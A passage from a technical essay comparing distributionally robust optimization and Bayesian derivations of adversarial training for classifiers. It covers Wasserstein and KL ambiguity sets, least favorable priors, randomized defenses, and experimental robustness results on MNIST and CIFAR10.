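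Suppose $P$ puts half its probability at 0 and half at 10, while $Q$ puts half at 1 and half at 13. The optimal plan moves 0 to 1 and 10 to 13, an average distance of 2, so $W_1 = 2$. $W_2$ is about 2.24, because squaring gives more weight to the longer move. As $p$ grows toward infinity, $W_p$ approaches the length of the longer move, so $W_\infty = 3$.

In classification, the plan must also keep the labels fixed. Otherwise the attacker could raise the loss by relabeling a picture of a 2 as a 7, without changing a pixel. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, prevent this by giving any change of label an infinite cost. *Adversarial flows* (2024) similarly uses a distance that acts like $W_\infty$ on the inputs and is finite only if no label changes.

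### Adversarial training as a special case

With labels fixed, adversarial training is DRO over the $\infty$-Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the data distribution $P$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] = \sup_{W_\infty(P,Q) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, stated this result in 2017. The proof has two halves.

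Moving every input to its worst perturbation gives a distribution in the ball, because no input moves further than $\varepsilon$. The expected loss under this distribution is the adversarial training loss, so the supremum is at least that large. Conversely, for any $Q$ in the ball, some plan produces it without moving any input further than $\varepsilon$. The loss at each destination is then at most the largest loss in the perturbation ball around the starting point. Averaging over the data shows that the expected loss under $Q$ is at most the adversarial training loss.

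The first half requires a worst perturbation to exist. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) ensures this by assuming that the loss is continuous or takes only finitely many values. Cross-entropy on an ordinary network meets the first condition, and counting errors meets the second. For an infinite population, the worst perturbations must also together define a proper distribution. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) shows that they do for error counts. If $A$ is a set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, the most probability an attacker can move into $A$ is the probability that an original input lies within $\varepsilon$ of $A$. A fixed rule that sends each input to one destination achieves this maximum, so the attacker gains nothing by randomizing.

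Both derivations of adversarial training end with a point mass on the worst perturbation of each input, but it enters at different stages. The Bayesian defender of Arce and colleagues assumes it at the start, as her forecast of what the attacker will do. The DRO defender starts with every distribution in the ball and gets the point mass by solving the inner maximization, without claiming to know that the attacker will choose it.

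### A budget the attacker can share out

For a finite $p$, the Wasserstein ball limits only an average of the movements, so the attacker can move some inputs less and others more. Suppose there are two training images and $\varepsilon = 1$. To fool the network, the attacker must move the first image by 0.5 and the second by 1.3. If he may move each image by at most 1, he can fool the network only on the first. Under $W_1$, he may move the images by 1 on average, or 2 in total, so he can fool the network on both with a total movement of 1.8.

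Higher orders give the long move more weight. Under $W_2$ the squared moves can add up to at most 2, and the attacker's add up to $0.25 + 1.69 = 1.94$. Under $W_3$ the cubed moves would add up to 2.32, which is over the limit of 2. But a distribution can split an image's probability between two places, so he moves 85% of the second image's probability and leaves the rest. At $p = 10$ he can move only 14% of it, and as $p \to \infty$ he can move none.

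Staib and Jegelka proved that for every $p$ the DRO loss is at least as large as the adversarial training loss with the same $\varepsilon$. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) also finds that the attacker who moves the distribution is more powerful. This follows from the first half of the proof above, because if no input moves further than $\varepsilon$, the average movement can't exceed $\varepsilon$.

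It is less clear that defenders should worry about this stronger attacker. Someone who makes phishing pages might well divide a fixed number of working hours among them this way. But in image classification, $\varepsilon$ is meant to limit changes to those people won't notice, and leaving one image alone doesn't make changes to another harder to see.

Staib and Jegelka instead wanted the larger set because robustness on training images may not carry over to new ones. If the true population lies within a distance $\varepsilon_1$ of the training data, training with radius $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$ also covers the population after an attacker has moved each of its inputs by up to $\varepsilon_2$. The argument is sound, but a new photograph is usually much further from every training photograph than an imperceptible change would move it, so the required $\varepsilon_1$ is likely to be far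 larger than the attacks.

Their algorithm stores a separate budget for each training image. For each batch, it pools the budgets, searches for the most damaging joint change, and records how much of the pool each image used. On MNIST, they started every budget at 0.1 and trained with orders from 2 to 7. As the order rose, the individual budgets clustered around 0.1, and the test errors approached those of one-step adversarial training, as the theory predicts. But the network most robust to a multi-step attack came from ordinary adversarial training with multi-step attacks. Staib and Jegelka suggest that their search may have failed to find the worst distribution, or that training against a stronger joint attacker somewhat reduces protection against the ordinary one.

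### Charging for movement

Sinha and colleagues, working at the same time, gave up the fixed radius and charged the attacker for movement. Let $c(x', x)$ be the cost of moving $x$ to $x'$, such as half the squared Euclidean distance, and let $W_c$ be the average cost of the cheapest plan. The attacker now maximizes the expected loss minus $\kappa$ times this cost. (Sinha and colleagues write $\gamma$ for the price $\kappa$.)

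Since $W_c$ is the minimum over plans, subtracting it lets the attacker choose the plan as well as the distribution:

$$\sup_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[L] - \kappa W_c(Q,P)\big\} = \sup_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[L(\theta, x', y) - \kappa\, c(x', x)\big].$$

The plan has to start from the data distribution, but nothing else ties the inputs together. The attacker can therefore pick the best destination for each input separately, and the search over distributions becomes one search per image:

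$$\sup_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[L] - \kappa W_c(Q,P)\big\} = \mathbb{E}_P\big[\phi_\kappa(\theta; x, y)\big], \qquad \phi_\kappa(\theta; x, y) = \sup_{x'} \big\{L(\theta, x', y) - \kappa\, c(x', x)\big\}.$$

This also bounds the original problem. If $Q$ is within a radius $\rho$, its movement costs at most $\kappa\rho$, so $\mathbb{E}_Q[L] \le \kappa\rho + \mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\kappa]$ for any price. A duality theorem adds that the best price makes the bound exact when the loss and the cost are continuous:

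$$\sup_{W_c(Q,P) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[L] = \inf_{\kappa \ge 0} \big\{\kappa\rho + \mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\kappa]\big\}.$$

The attacker's problem is easy to solve when the penalty coefficient is large enough. Suppose that moving an image by $\delta$ in some direction changes its loss from $L_0$ to $L_0 + \delta + \delta^2$. A penalty coefficient of 4 subtracts $2\delta^2$, so the attacker maximizes $\delta - \delta^2$, which peaks only at $\delta = 0.5$. If the slope were 0.1 instead of 1, he would move the image by only 0.05, so he still moves vulnerable inputs farther. With a coefficient below 2, the loss rises faster than the penalty, and he would move the image as far as he could. In general, the coefficient has to exceed the largest curvature of the loss as a function of the input. The penalized loss is then strictly concave, and gradient ascent finds its only maximum.

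Having a single maximum also avoids the problem of tied perturbations in Danskin's theorem, so the gradient at the attacked input is the correct one. Training proceeds in the usual rounds, except that about 15 gradient steps on the loss minus the cost replace PGD. Sinha and colleagues prove that this approaches a stationary point of the penalized objective, where the gradient is zero, about as fast as ordinary training does on its own objective. In practice, it took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, similar to other adversarial training.

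Their certificate applies to the population that the training data came from. With probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$, and for every $\theta$, $\rho$ and $\kappa$ at once,

$$\sup_{W_c(Q,P) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[L] \;\le\; \kappa\rho + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_\kappa(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \text{error}_N(t).$$

The error term shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The inequality requires a bounded loss and independent training examples. It holds for any penalty $\kappa$, but the developer can only be sure of computing $\phi_\kappa$ when the loss is smooth and $\kappa$ exceeds the curvature of the loss. The smoothness condition excludes networks built from the unit $\max(0, z)$, which has a kink at zero and makes the exact search NP-hard, so Sinha and colleagues use a smooth replacement.

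A high penalty on perturbations also keeps attacks small, so the guarantee covers only modest robustness. On MNIST, at the penalty used in the paper, the penalized loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. The network kept at least 99% clean accuracy and withstood PGD better than networks trained on PGD with a matching budget. With half the penalty, the condition failed for more than 10% of the images and the methods became hard to tell apart. In a separate comparison with networks trained against maximum-norm attacks, the paper's method did worse against large attacks. The paper also acknowledges that the error term may be too large for security-critical use, because it grows with the complexity of the network.

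For a fixed set of test images, the developer can drop the error term, and the same expression then bounds the average loss under the usual attack on each image. In the one-direction example, a move of 0.5 gives $\rho = 0.125$, so the bound is $4 \times 0.125 + L_0 + 0.25 = L_0 + 0.75$. This equals the loss at that distance, so the bound is exact there.

Later work tries to avoid the penalty condition. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) uses sensitivity analysis to design attacks on a whole distribution, and gives certified bounds on accuracy that also cover ordinary attacks on single images. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) bases its training methods on such attacks, because searching over all distributions still takes too much computation in most cases.

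### Charging for surprise

The defender can instead measure distance by the KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_Q[\log(q/p)]$, where $q$ and $p$ are the densities of $Q$ and $P$. It compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same events and ignores how far apart those events are. It is infinite if $Q$ gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under $P$. A KL ball around the training data therefore contains only reweighted versions of the training images. To represent an attacker who alters images, $P$ must already give probability to the perturbations he can choose. From here on, $P$ is a reference distribution over the perturbations of one input, such as the uniform distribution on the ball of allowed perturbations.

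Suppose that the attacker maximizes the expected loss minus $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)/\gamma$. The solution is

$$\max_Q \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[L] - \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\Big\} = \frac{1}{\gamma}\log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\gamma L}\big], \qquad q_\gamma = \frac{p\, e^{\gamma L}}{\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\gamma L}]}.$$

To prove it, take logarithms in the definition of $q_\gamma$ and solve for the loss, which gives $L = \frac{1}{\gamma}\log(q_\gamma/p) + \frac{1}{\gamma}\log \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\gamma L}]$. Substituting this into the attacker's objective gives

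$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L] - \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\gamma L}\big] - \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_\gamma).$$

Only the last term depends on $Q$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best choice is $Q = Q_\gamma$.

With a uniform $P$, this is the attack density that Ding and colleagues use in Abram. They motivate it as a Bayesian posterior, but DRO also yields it without Bayes' theorem, as the worst-case distribution under a penalty for departing from uniform noise. Rewarding entropy, as Dong and colleagues do, gives the same density, because the entropy of a distribution on the ball is a constant minus its KL divergence from the uniform distribution.

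The maximum value, $\frac{1}{\gamma}\log \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\gamma L}]$, is often called a soft maximum. In the earlier example with two equally likely attacks and losses of 0.11 and 2.30, it rises from the average loss to the worst-case loss as $\gamma$ grows. The expected loss under $Q_\gamma$, which Abram minimizes, also rises from the average to the worst case.

| $\gamma$ | Soft maximum | Expected loss under $Q_\gamma$ |
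|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.30 |
| Toward infinity | 2.30 | 2.30 |

In the earlier image example, concentrating on the rare damaging perturbations raises the loss by 5 but incurs a penalty of $50/\gamma$, so $\gamma$ had to reach about 10 for the gain to offset the penalty.

### Two objectives with the same attacker

Both columns of the table use the same attack distribution, but they are different functions of the network's parameters. Call the soft maximum $G(\theta)$ and the expected loss $F(\theta)$. The gradient of $F$, as in Abram, is the average gradient under $Q_\gamma$ plus a covariance term. The gradient of $G$ is the average alone:

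$$\nabla G = \mathbb{E}_{Q_\gamma}[\nabla_\theta L].$$

A change in $\theta$ shifts $Q_\gamma$, but the shift has no first-order effect on $G$, because $Q_\gamma$ already maximizes the quantity that the defender minimizes. $F$ leaves out the attacker's KL penalty, so $Q_\gamma$ doesn't maximize $F$, and the covariance term remains in the gradient of $F$.

The difference can reverse the defender's preference between two networks. Take $\gamma = 1$, and suppose a second network is worse because it gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 under the weak attack, down from 0.9, and the same probability as the first under the strong attack. The soft maximum $G$ rises from 1.71 to 1.76, but the expected loss falls from 2.08 to 2.05 because the attacker now uses the weak attack more often. Minimizing $G$ never favors a network that is worse in this way, since raising the loss at any perturbation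 raises $G$.

A developer who samples attacks from $Q_\gamma$, holds them fixed and updates the parameters therefore follows the gradient of $G$. This is a correct way to solve a DRO problem, and minimizing $G$ is probably a more sensible aim than minimizing $F$.

### From one prior to all of them

The Bayesian defender fits into the same framework. Let $\mathcal{U}$ now be a set of attack distributions, each describing how the attacker alters any given input. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains a single distribution, the supremum is the expected loss under that distribution, and DRO is averaged training. If it contains several, the defender prepares for the worst of several priors, which statisticians call robust Bayes. If it contains every distribution on the perturbation ball, the supremum is the largest loss in the ball, and DRO is adversarial training.

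The spam filters illustrate all three. The company's first forecast was that the cost of a disguise lies between 0 and 1, and an alternative was that it lies between 0 and 0.5.

| Ambiguity set | Keyword filter lets through | Sender filter lets through | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast only | 36% | 41% | Keyword filter |
| Both forecasts | 52% | 42% | Sender filter |
| Every attack distribution | 60% | 50% | Sender filter |

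The hedged defender who put probability $w$ on the most damaging perturbation also fits the distributionally robust view. Her loss, $(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_p[L] + w \max L$, is the worst case over all attackers who follow her forecast $p$ with probability $1-w$ and otherwise choose any perturbation in the ball.

The exact Bayesian likelihood lies on the other side of the average. With $\gamma = -1$, the soft-maximum formula becomes $-\log \mathbb{E}_P[e^{-L}]$. For cross-entropy, $e^{-L}$ is the probability of the correct label, so this is the exact Bayesian loss when $P$ is the attack distribution. The identity becomes a minimum:

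$$-\log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-L}\big] = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[L] + \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\big\}.$$

In the two-attack example its value is 0.69, compared with 1.20 for the average. The minimizing $Q$ gives the weak attack a probability of 0.9, the same weight it had in the gradient of the exact likelihood. In this sense, a defender who trains on the exact likelihood plans for an attacker who favors the weak attack more than she forecast, with a penalty for departing from that forecast. A fully Bayesian treatment of a spread-out attack distribution is therefore further from adversarial training than plain averaging is.

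DRO does not estimate how likely each attack is. The worst distribution is a by-product of the search and changes whenever the network changes. The company can learn from it that the sender filter will let through at most 50% of spam, but not how much spam to expect next month or whether a third filter would be worth its price. The deployed Bayesian defense can't use it to infer the original of an altered image either, because that requires probabilities for attacks that may have happened. As Shapiro and colleagues describe in general terms, a posterior gives each possibility a probability, whereas an ambiguity set treats everything inside it alike.

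The set of distributions is still a model of the attacker, a point that *On adversarial robustness and the use of Wasserstein ascent-descent dynamics* (2023) makes about the perturbation ball. *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* extends to DRO its criticism that attackers may exceed the assumed limits. A larger set would address this criticism, but the defender would then prepare for attackers she has no reason to expect.

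### Bayesian DRO

Shapiro and colleagues combine the two approaches for decisions under uncertainty in general. The decision-maker has a family of models $P_\eta$ of the data and a posterior over the parameter $\eta$, but doubts that any model in the family is exactly right. For each $\eta$ she takes the worst case over a KL ball of radius $r$ around $P_\eta$, then averages over the posterior:

$$\min_d \; \mathbb{E}_{\eta \mid \mathcal{D}}\Big[\sup_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_\eta) \le r} \mathbb{E}_Q[\mathrm{loss}(d)]\Big].$$

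If each ball contains only its own center, this is the ordinary Bayesian average. If every $\eta$ has the same ambiguity set, it is ordinary DRO. The KL identity turns each inner problem into a search over one number:

$$\sup_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_\eta) \le r} \mathbb{E}_Q[\mathrm{loss}] = \inf_{\gamma > 0} \Big\{\frac{r}{\gamma} + \frac{1}{\gamma}\log \mathbb{E}_{P_\eta}\big[e^{\gamma\,\mathrm{loss}}\big]\Big\}.$$

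For a small radius $r$, the worst-case expected loss is approximately the mean loss plus $\sqrt{2r}$ times the loss's standard deviation, so the decision-maker penalizes variable outcomes. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the model closest to the truth, but the ball around that model keeps its radius unless she shrinks it.

Suppose the company thinks spammers will disguise either 20% or 60% of their messages against the keyword filter, and considers both equally likely. The average is 40%, so the company expects the filter to let through 36% of spam. With $r = 0.02$, the worst-case shares of disguised messages are about 28% and 70%. Their average is 49%, which raises the expected leakage to about 40%.

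Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, object that this averages many worst cases and so has no single worst-case distribution that a decision-maker could inspect. The objection seems too strong, because for a fixed decision, mixing the separate worst cases in proportion to the posterior gives one distribution with the same expected loss. In the example, spammers disguise 49% of their messages under this distribution.

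Their own method does give a simpler problem, because it uses one ambiguity set for the whole posterior. They propose two such sets. The first is a KL ball around the posterior predictive distribution, which is the average of the models and in the example has 40% of messages disguised. Its worst case is again the exponentially weighted distribution, with the predictive distribution in place of uniform noise. The second set contains every $Q$ whose KL divergence from the models, averaged over the posterior, is at most $r$. In the example, this is a ball around the distribution with 38% of messages disguised. It is empty unless $r$ is at least 0.09, because no single distribution is close to both the 20% and 60% models.

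They tested both on an inventory problem with 20 observations. When the computer could draw only 25 or 100 samples, their methods often gave a better combination of average cost and variability than the method of Shapiro and colleagues. With 900 samples, the difference mostly disappeared. On a portfolio of 28 stocks, the second version performed about as well as the older method and took about 0.01 seconds to solve instead of several seconds. The first version did worse.

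None of these experiments involved an attacker. The fast form of the second version needs a family of models with convenient formulas, which neural networks lack. In the adversarial case, $\eta$ would describe the attacker's aims and costs, and the ball around each model would allow for the attacker's departures from that model. Shapiro and colleagues also sketch a variant that treats the models as correct but takes the worst case over distributions near the posterior. It would suit a defender who can describe the kinds of attacker she may face but isn't sure how common each one is.

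## Whether the derivation is exact, and what it proves

The Bayesian derivation of adversarial training reaches the right formula, but one of its steps contradicts the probability model it starts from. This step can be repaired in two ways, but even then the derivation shows less about the merits of worst-case training than its wording suggests.

### An attack that depends on the label

The attack distribution of Arce and colleagues, $p(x' \mid x, \theta)$, must leave out the label, because in their model the label comes last and depends on the attacked input. But Proposition 3 puts all the probability on the input with the largest loss, and which input that is usually depends on the label. The proof therefore needs an attacker who knows the label before it is generated.

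Arce and colleagues don't discuss the consequences, but a reader can check them with simple arithmetic. Suppose there are two labels, and the probability that the network gives to label 1 ranges from 0.4 to 0.7 over the perturbation ball. If the true label is 1, its probability at the worst input is 0.4. If the true label is 0, the worst input is where label 1 has probability 0.7, so the true label gets 0.3. The proof uses 0.4 and 0.3 as the likelihoods of the two possible labels, but they add up to 0.7. If the attack distribution didn't depend on the label, the likelihoods would always add up to 1, because the two probabilities add up to 1 at every altered input.

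For any number of labels, the total is

$$Z(\theta) = \sum_{c} \min_{z \in B(x,\varepsilon)} p(c \mid z, \theta) \le 1,$$

and it equals 1 only if the network's output is the same everywhere in the ball. A total of 0.7 would do no harm if every network had the same total, since a constant factor cancels in Bayes' theorem. Here the total changes with $\theta$.

Dividing by $Z$ gives a proper likelihood, with values of 0.57 and 0.43, but it also changes which network ranks higher. An example is the comparison between the network above and one that gives both labels probability 0.5 throughout the ball, when the true label is 1.

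| Network | Min-max loss | Loss after dividing by $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output varies from 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Output constant at 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The constant network has a lower loss than the varying one under min-max training, but a higher loss under the corrected likelihood. The two losses differ by $-\log Z$, which penalizes a network whose output varies over the ball. The corrected likelihood removes this penalty, which is part of what makes min-max training robust.

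A more general result confirms that the min-max loss isn't a likelihood in disguise. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, prove that weighting parameters by exp(−loss) is ordinary Bayesian updating only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends on the data alone. That term would let us multiply each label's value by its own fixed factor. But two constant networks, with outputs of 0.5 and 0.6, have equal totals only if both labels get the same factor, and the varying network's total is then still 30% lower. (The quick test in their corollary omits this factor, although their theorem allows it.)

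The same mismatch affects most of the attack distributions that Arce and colleagues train on. Their gradient attacks usually increase the loss at the true label, and their learned attacker receives the label as an input. In their mixture, only the random noise and the entropy attack don't use the label, and their combined probability is 0.6. The mismatch is a problem for the statistical interpretation of the trained networks, but it doesn't imply that they are less robust.

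An attacker who doesn't know the label could attack the network's own prediction. Suppose the network gives label 1 a probability of 0.6 on the clean input, and he lowers it to 0.4. The likelihoods of labels 1 and 0 are then 0.4 and 0.6, which sum to 1, so the Bayesian model is consistent. But if the true label is 0, his attack helps the defender by raising that label's probability from 0.4 to 0.6, so this exact Bayesian limit is no longer adversarial training.

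### Repairing the derivation

One repair is to treat the defender's problem as a decision, as in adversarial risk analysis (ARA). The label now comes first, then the attacker sees it and chooses $x'$, and the defender incurs a loss. The defender's losses under different labels don't have to sum to a fixed total, so the forecast $p(x' \mid x, y, \theta)$ is legitimate, and putting all its mass on the worst input gives the min-max objective exactly.

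This order of events is also more realistic, since a spammer knows that his message is spam. Rios Insua and colleagues tested a simple spam filter against a spammer who added one word common in legitimate mail. The filter missed 50% of spam, up from 19%, but its false-alarm rate stayed the same because the spammer altered only spam.

Under ARA, the defender chooses the network's parameters. She has no posterior over them, so the steps about the MAP estimate and the flat prior no longer apply. She can still penalize large weights, but the penalty no longer represents a prior belief about the parameters.

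The other repair keeps a distribution over the parameters but gives up the likelihood. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, replace Bayes' theorem with

$$\pi(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto \exp\{-\ell(\theta, \mathcal{D})\}\, \pi(\theta),$$

where $\ell$ can be any loss for which the right side has a finite, positive total over $\theta$. They derive this generalized posterior by looking for the distribution $\nu$ over parameters that minimizes the expected loss plus $\mathrm{KL}(\nu \| \pi)$, the penalty for moving away from the prior. They choose the KL divergence because they want updating to be coherent, meaning that two pieces of data should lead to the same result whether they arrive together or one after the other. If $\ell$ is a negative log-likelihood, the formula is Bayes' theorem.

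For adversarial training, $\ell$ is the sum over training inputs of the largest loss in the ball around each input. With a flat prior, the generalized posterior peaks at the min-max solution, so the last steps of Proposition 3 hold without any quantity having to sum to 1 over labels.

However, the defender now has to choose an arbitrary scale for the loss, which a likelihood would have fixed. If the two networks in the table start with equal prior probability, one example with label 1 gives the constant network a share of $0.5/(0.4+0.5)$, or 56%. Multiplying the loss by 10 raises that share to 90%.

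The meaning of the 56% is also unclear. Bissiri and colleagues consider the generalized posterior a valid expression of belief. McAlinn and Takanashi accept this only when the loss is a negative log-likelihood. Otherwise they call the generalized posterior a "decision posterior", a rule for choosing parameters at random, and say its normalizing constant can't serve as evidence for comparing models. In adversarial training, for example, enlarging the ball can only raise each network's largest loss and so can only lower the constant. A defender who chose $\varepsilon$ to maximize the constant would never have a reason to prefer a positive $\varepsilon$ to zero, even if she faced many attackers.

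I think the ARA repair is better for a defender who wants a single network, because it needs fewer new assumptions and makes the attacker's knowledge of the label explicit in the forecast.

### The least favorable prior

With either repair, adversarial training is a special case of a broadly Bayesian method. But the maximum of any function equals its average under a point mass at the maximizer, so the same construction works for every worst-case rule. The construction therefore can't by itself show that a particular worst-case rule is bad.

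Decision theorists have long known a stronger connection. Call an attack distribution least favorable if even the best defense against it has a higher expected loss than the best defense against any other distribution. Unlike the point mass in Proposition 3, this distribution is fixed in advance and doesn't move when the defender changes her network. Let $Q^*$ be the least favorable distribution and $\theta^*$ the minimax choice. If the defender's guaranteed loss is the same value $V$ whichever player moves first, then

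$$V = \min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[L(\theta)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[L(\theta^*)] \;\le\; \max_Q \mathbb{E}_Q[L(\theta^*)] = V.$$

All the terms must be equal, so $\theta^*$ is also the best choice for a Bayesian who believes $Q^*$.

The company choosing between the keyword filter and the sender filter is in this position. Its least favorable forecast is that spammers will disguise every message. A Bayesian with this forecast installs the sender filter, and so does a worst-case defender. Similarly, suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities to two outcomes and is scored by cross-entropy loss. She minimizes her largest possible loss by giving each outcome a probability of 0.5, as she would if she thought them equally likely. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* treats the general case, in which the forecaster knows only that the true distribution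 belongs to some set. Her minimax forecast is the member of the set with the highest entropy.

Bayesians usually count a matching prior in a minimax rule's favor, since it means the rule is the best response to some coherent set of beliefs. The worst-case defender doesn't need to hold those beliefs herself, so the prior's existence doesn't show that she has chosen badly. To show that, a critic would need evidence that her attackers differ from the least favorable ones.

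### When a single network has no matching prior

The equality the proof relies on can fail if the defender must commit to one option. Suppose spammers can send a message as text or as an image, and the company must choose one of three filters.

| Defense | Text spam let through | Image spam let through | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Image filter | 60% | 20% | 60% |
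| General filter | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Coin flip between the first two | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The general filter is the minimax choice among the three, but it isn't the best response to any forecast, because whatever the share of image spam, either the text filter or the image filter lets through at most 40%. Flipping a coin for each message to choose between the text and image filters restores the equivalence. The coin flip guarantees 40% and is a best response to the least favorable forecast, an even split between text and images. But the guarantee holds only if the spammer can't learn the result of the flip before sending the message.

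*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the defender does better by choosing between two classifiers at random. Half of the inputs are labeled negative and lie at 0. The other half are labeled positive and are divided equally between −1 and 1. The attacker may perturb any input by up to 1. One classifier answers "positive" only below −1/2, and the other only above 1/2. Against either classifier alone, the attacker can make every answer wrong. If the defender picks one at random for each input, the attacker can make only three quarters of the answers wrong, because no single move of a negative input fools both classifiers. The example works only if the defender is restricted to these two classifiers and mixtures of them, since a classifier that always answered "negative" would be wrong only half the time, whatever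 the attacker did.

Their main theorem is much more general. Let $\mu$ be a distribution from which the defender draws a network for each input, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of attacked data distributions in which no input has moved further than $\varepsilon$. Then

$$\inf_\mu \max_{Q \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu,\, (x,y) \sim Q}[L(\theta,x,y)] = \max_{Q \in \mathcal{A}} \inf_\mu \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu,\, (x,y) \sim Q}[L(\theta,x,y)].$$

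The least favorable prior is the distribution $Q$ that attains the maximum on the right. It always exists under the theorem's conditions, but the best $\mu$ may exist only as a limit. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) extends the result to a regularized game. The theorem requires a bounded loss, so it applies when the loss counts errors but not when it is cross-entropy. A developer could meet this condition by capping the loss.

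The attacker in this game knows $\mu$ but not which network the defender will draw. A generalized posterior built from the min-max loss doesn't describe this game, because it scores each network by its own worst attack, as if the attacker knew which network had been drawn.

A single network is enough if the loss is convex in the parameters and the set of allowed parameters is convex. By Jensen's inequality, the network with the average parameters then does at least as well under every attack as a randomly drawn network does on average. Logistic regression with bounded weights and inputs meets these conditions, but deep networks don't.

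With cross-entropy loss, the defender can also replace the random draw with an average of several networks' predictions, as a Bayesian neural network does. Cross-entropy is convex in the predicted probability, so the average prediction's loss is never higher than the expected loss from drawing one network at random. She still needs several networks, and the argument doesn't apply when the loss is the number of errors.

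*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) avoids random answers in another way, by fixing a noisy classifier's random draws in advance and taking a majority vote. This should work if most draws resist each possible attack. In the example of Meunier and colleagues, though, the vote would always match the classifier drawn more often, so the attacker could target that one.

### How much randomizing helps

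*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies when a deterministic classifier and a deterministic attack can each be the best response to the other. This can happen when attacks carry no penalty. For example, if the inputs with each label form overlapping bell curves, the attacker shifts every input as far as he can toward the other curve, and the best boundary stays halfway between the curves.

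They prove that it can't happen if the attacker is penalized even slightly for altering inputs. He then moves only the inputs close enough to the boundary to cross it. The defender's best response is to change her answer in the strip he has emptied, which makes his old attack suboptimal. They also prove that mixing any classifier with the best response to its optimal attack lowers the defender's worst-case risk, minus the attacker's penalty, if the original classifier has enough weight.

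In an experiment on CIFAR10, the mixture used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network, trained on attacks against the first, the other 20%. Its accuracy was 55% under PGD and 80% on clean images, compared with 42% and 83% for adversarial training alone.

The gain is probably overstated. An attacker could ignore the second network and attack only the first. If the first network is as robust as the adversarially trained one in the comparison, the mixture's accuracy would then be at most $0.8 \times 42\% + 0.2 \times 100\% = 53.6\%$. For the Carlini and Wagner attack with the largest budget, the same calculation gives at most 48%, but Pinot and colleagues report 53%. They therefore seem to have missed stronger attacks on the mixture that were easy to find.

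Meunier and colleagues trained every network in their mixture against attacks on the whole mixture. Robust accuracy was a little over one percentage point higher than with adversarial training, with no loss of clean accuracy. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. They took the better of two runs for each setup and say it is hard to draw precise conclusions.

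### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians can accept all this and still defend the derivation, because they value it for more than what it implies about worst-case training. Arce and colleagues claim that their framework "makes all assumptions transparent". A defender who writes the min-max formula as a limit of a larger model can see what the formula assumes and change one assumption at a time, such as the assumption that the attacker alters every input.

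A least favorable prior can be useful in the same way. If a company learns that its choice of filter is optimal only when nearly all spam is disguised, it can check how much of last month's spam was disguised. Old mail won't settle how spammers will respond to a new filter, but the company at least knows it needs to estimate how much of their spam will be disguised.

The claim of transparency does not hold for the label, which the notation for the attack distribution omits. But the proof is explicit enough for a reader to notice the omission, which would be much harder with the min-max formula alone.

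## What experiments show about robustness under averaged training

A training method can produce robust networks even if its derivation is flawed, so its robustness has to be tested. Arce and colleagues report the largest gains for averaged training, but the size of those gains depends heavily on which version of adversarial training is used as the baseline. Against better-trained baselines, averaged training is either one or two percentage points more robust or less robust.

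### Bayesian networks on MNIST

Arce and colleagues train small networks with two convolutional layers to recognize MNIST digits. All the networks are Bayesian, including the undefended one and the adversarially trained one. The attacker may change an image by a Euclidean distance of at most 2. The attack can be a single gradient step, 50 steps of PGD, or a method from *Attacking Bayes* (2024) that spends 25 steps raising the loss and 25 raising the entropy of the prediction. The table gives the share of digits that each network classifies correctly.

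| Training | Clean | One-step attack | 50-step PGD | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Adversarial training, half clean inputs | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Noisy one-step attacks only | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Noisy one-step attacks, half clean inputs | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
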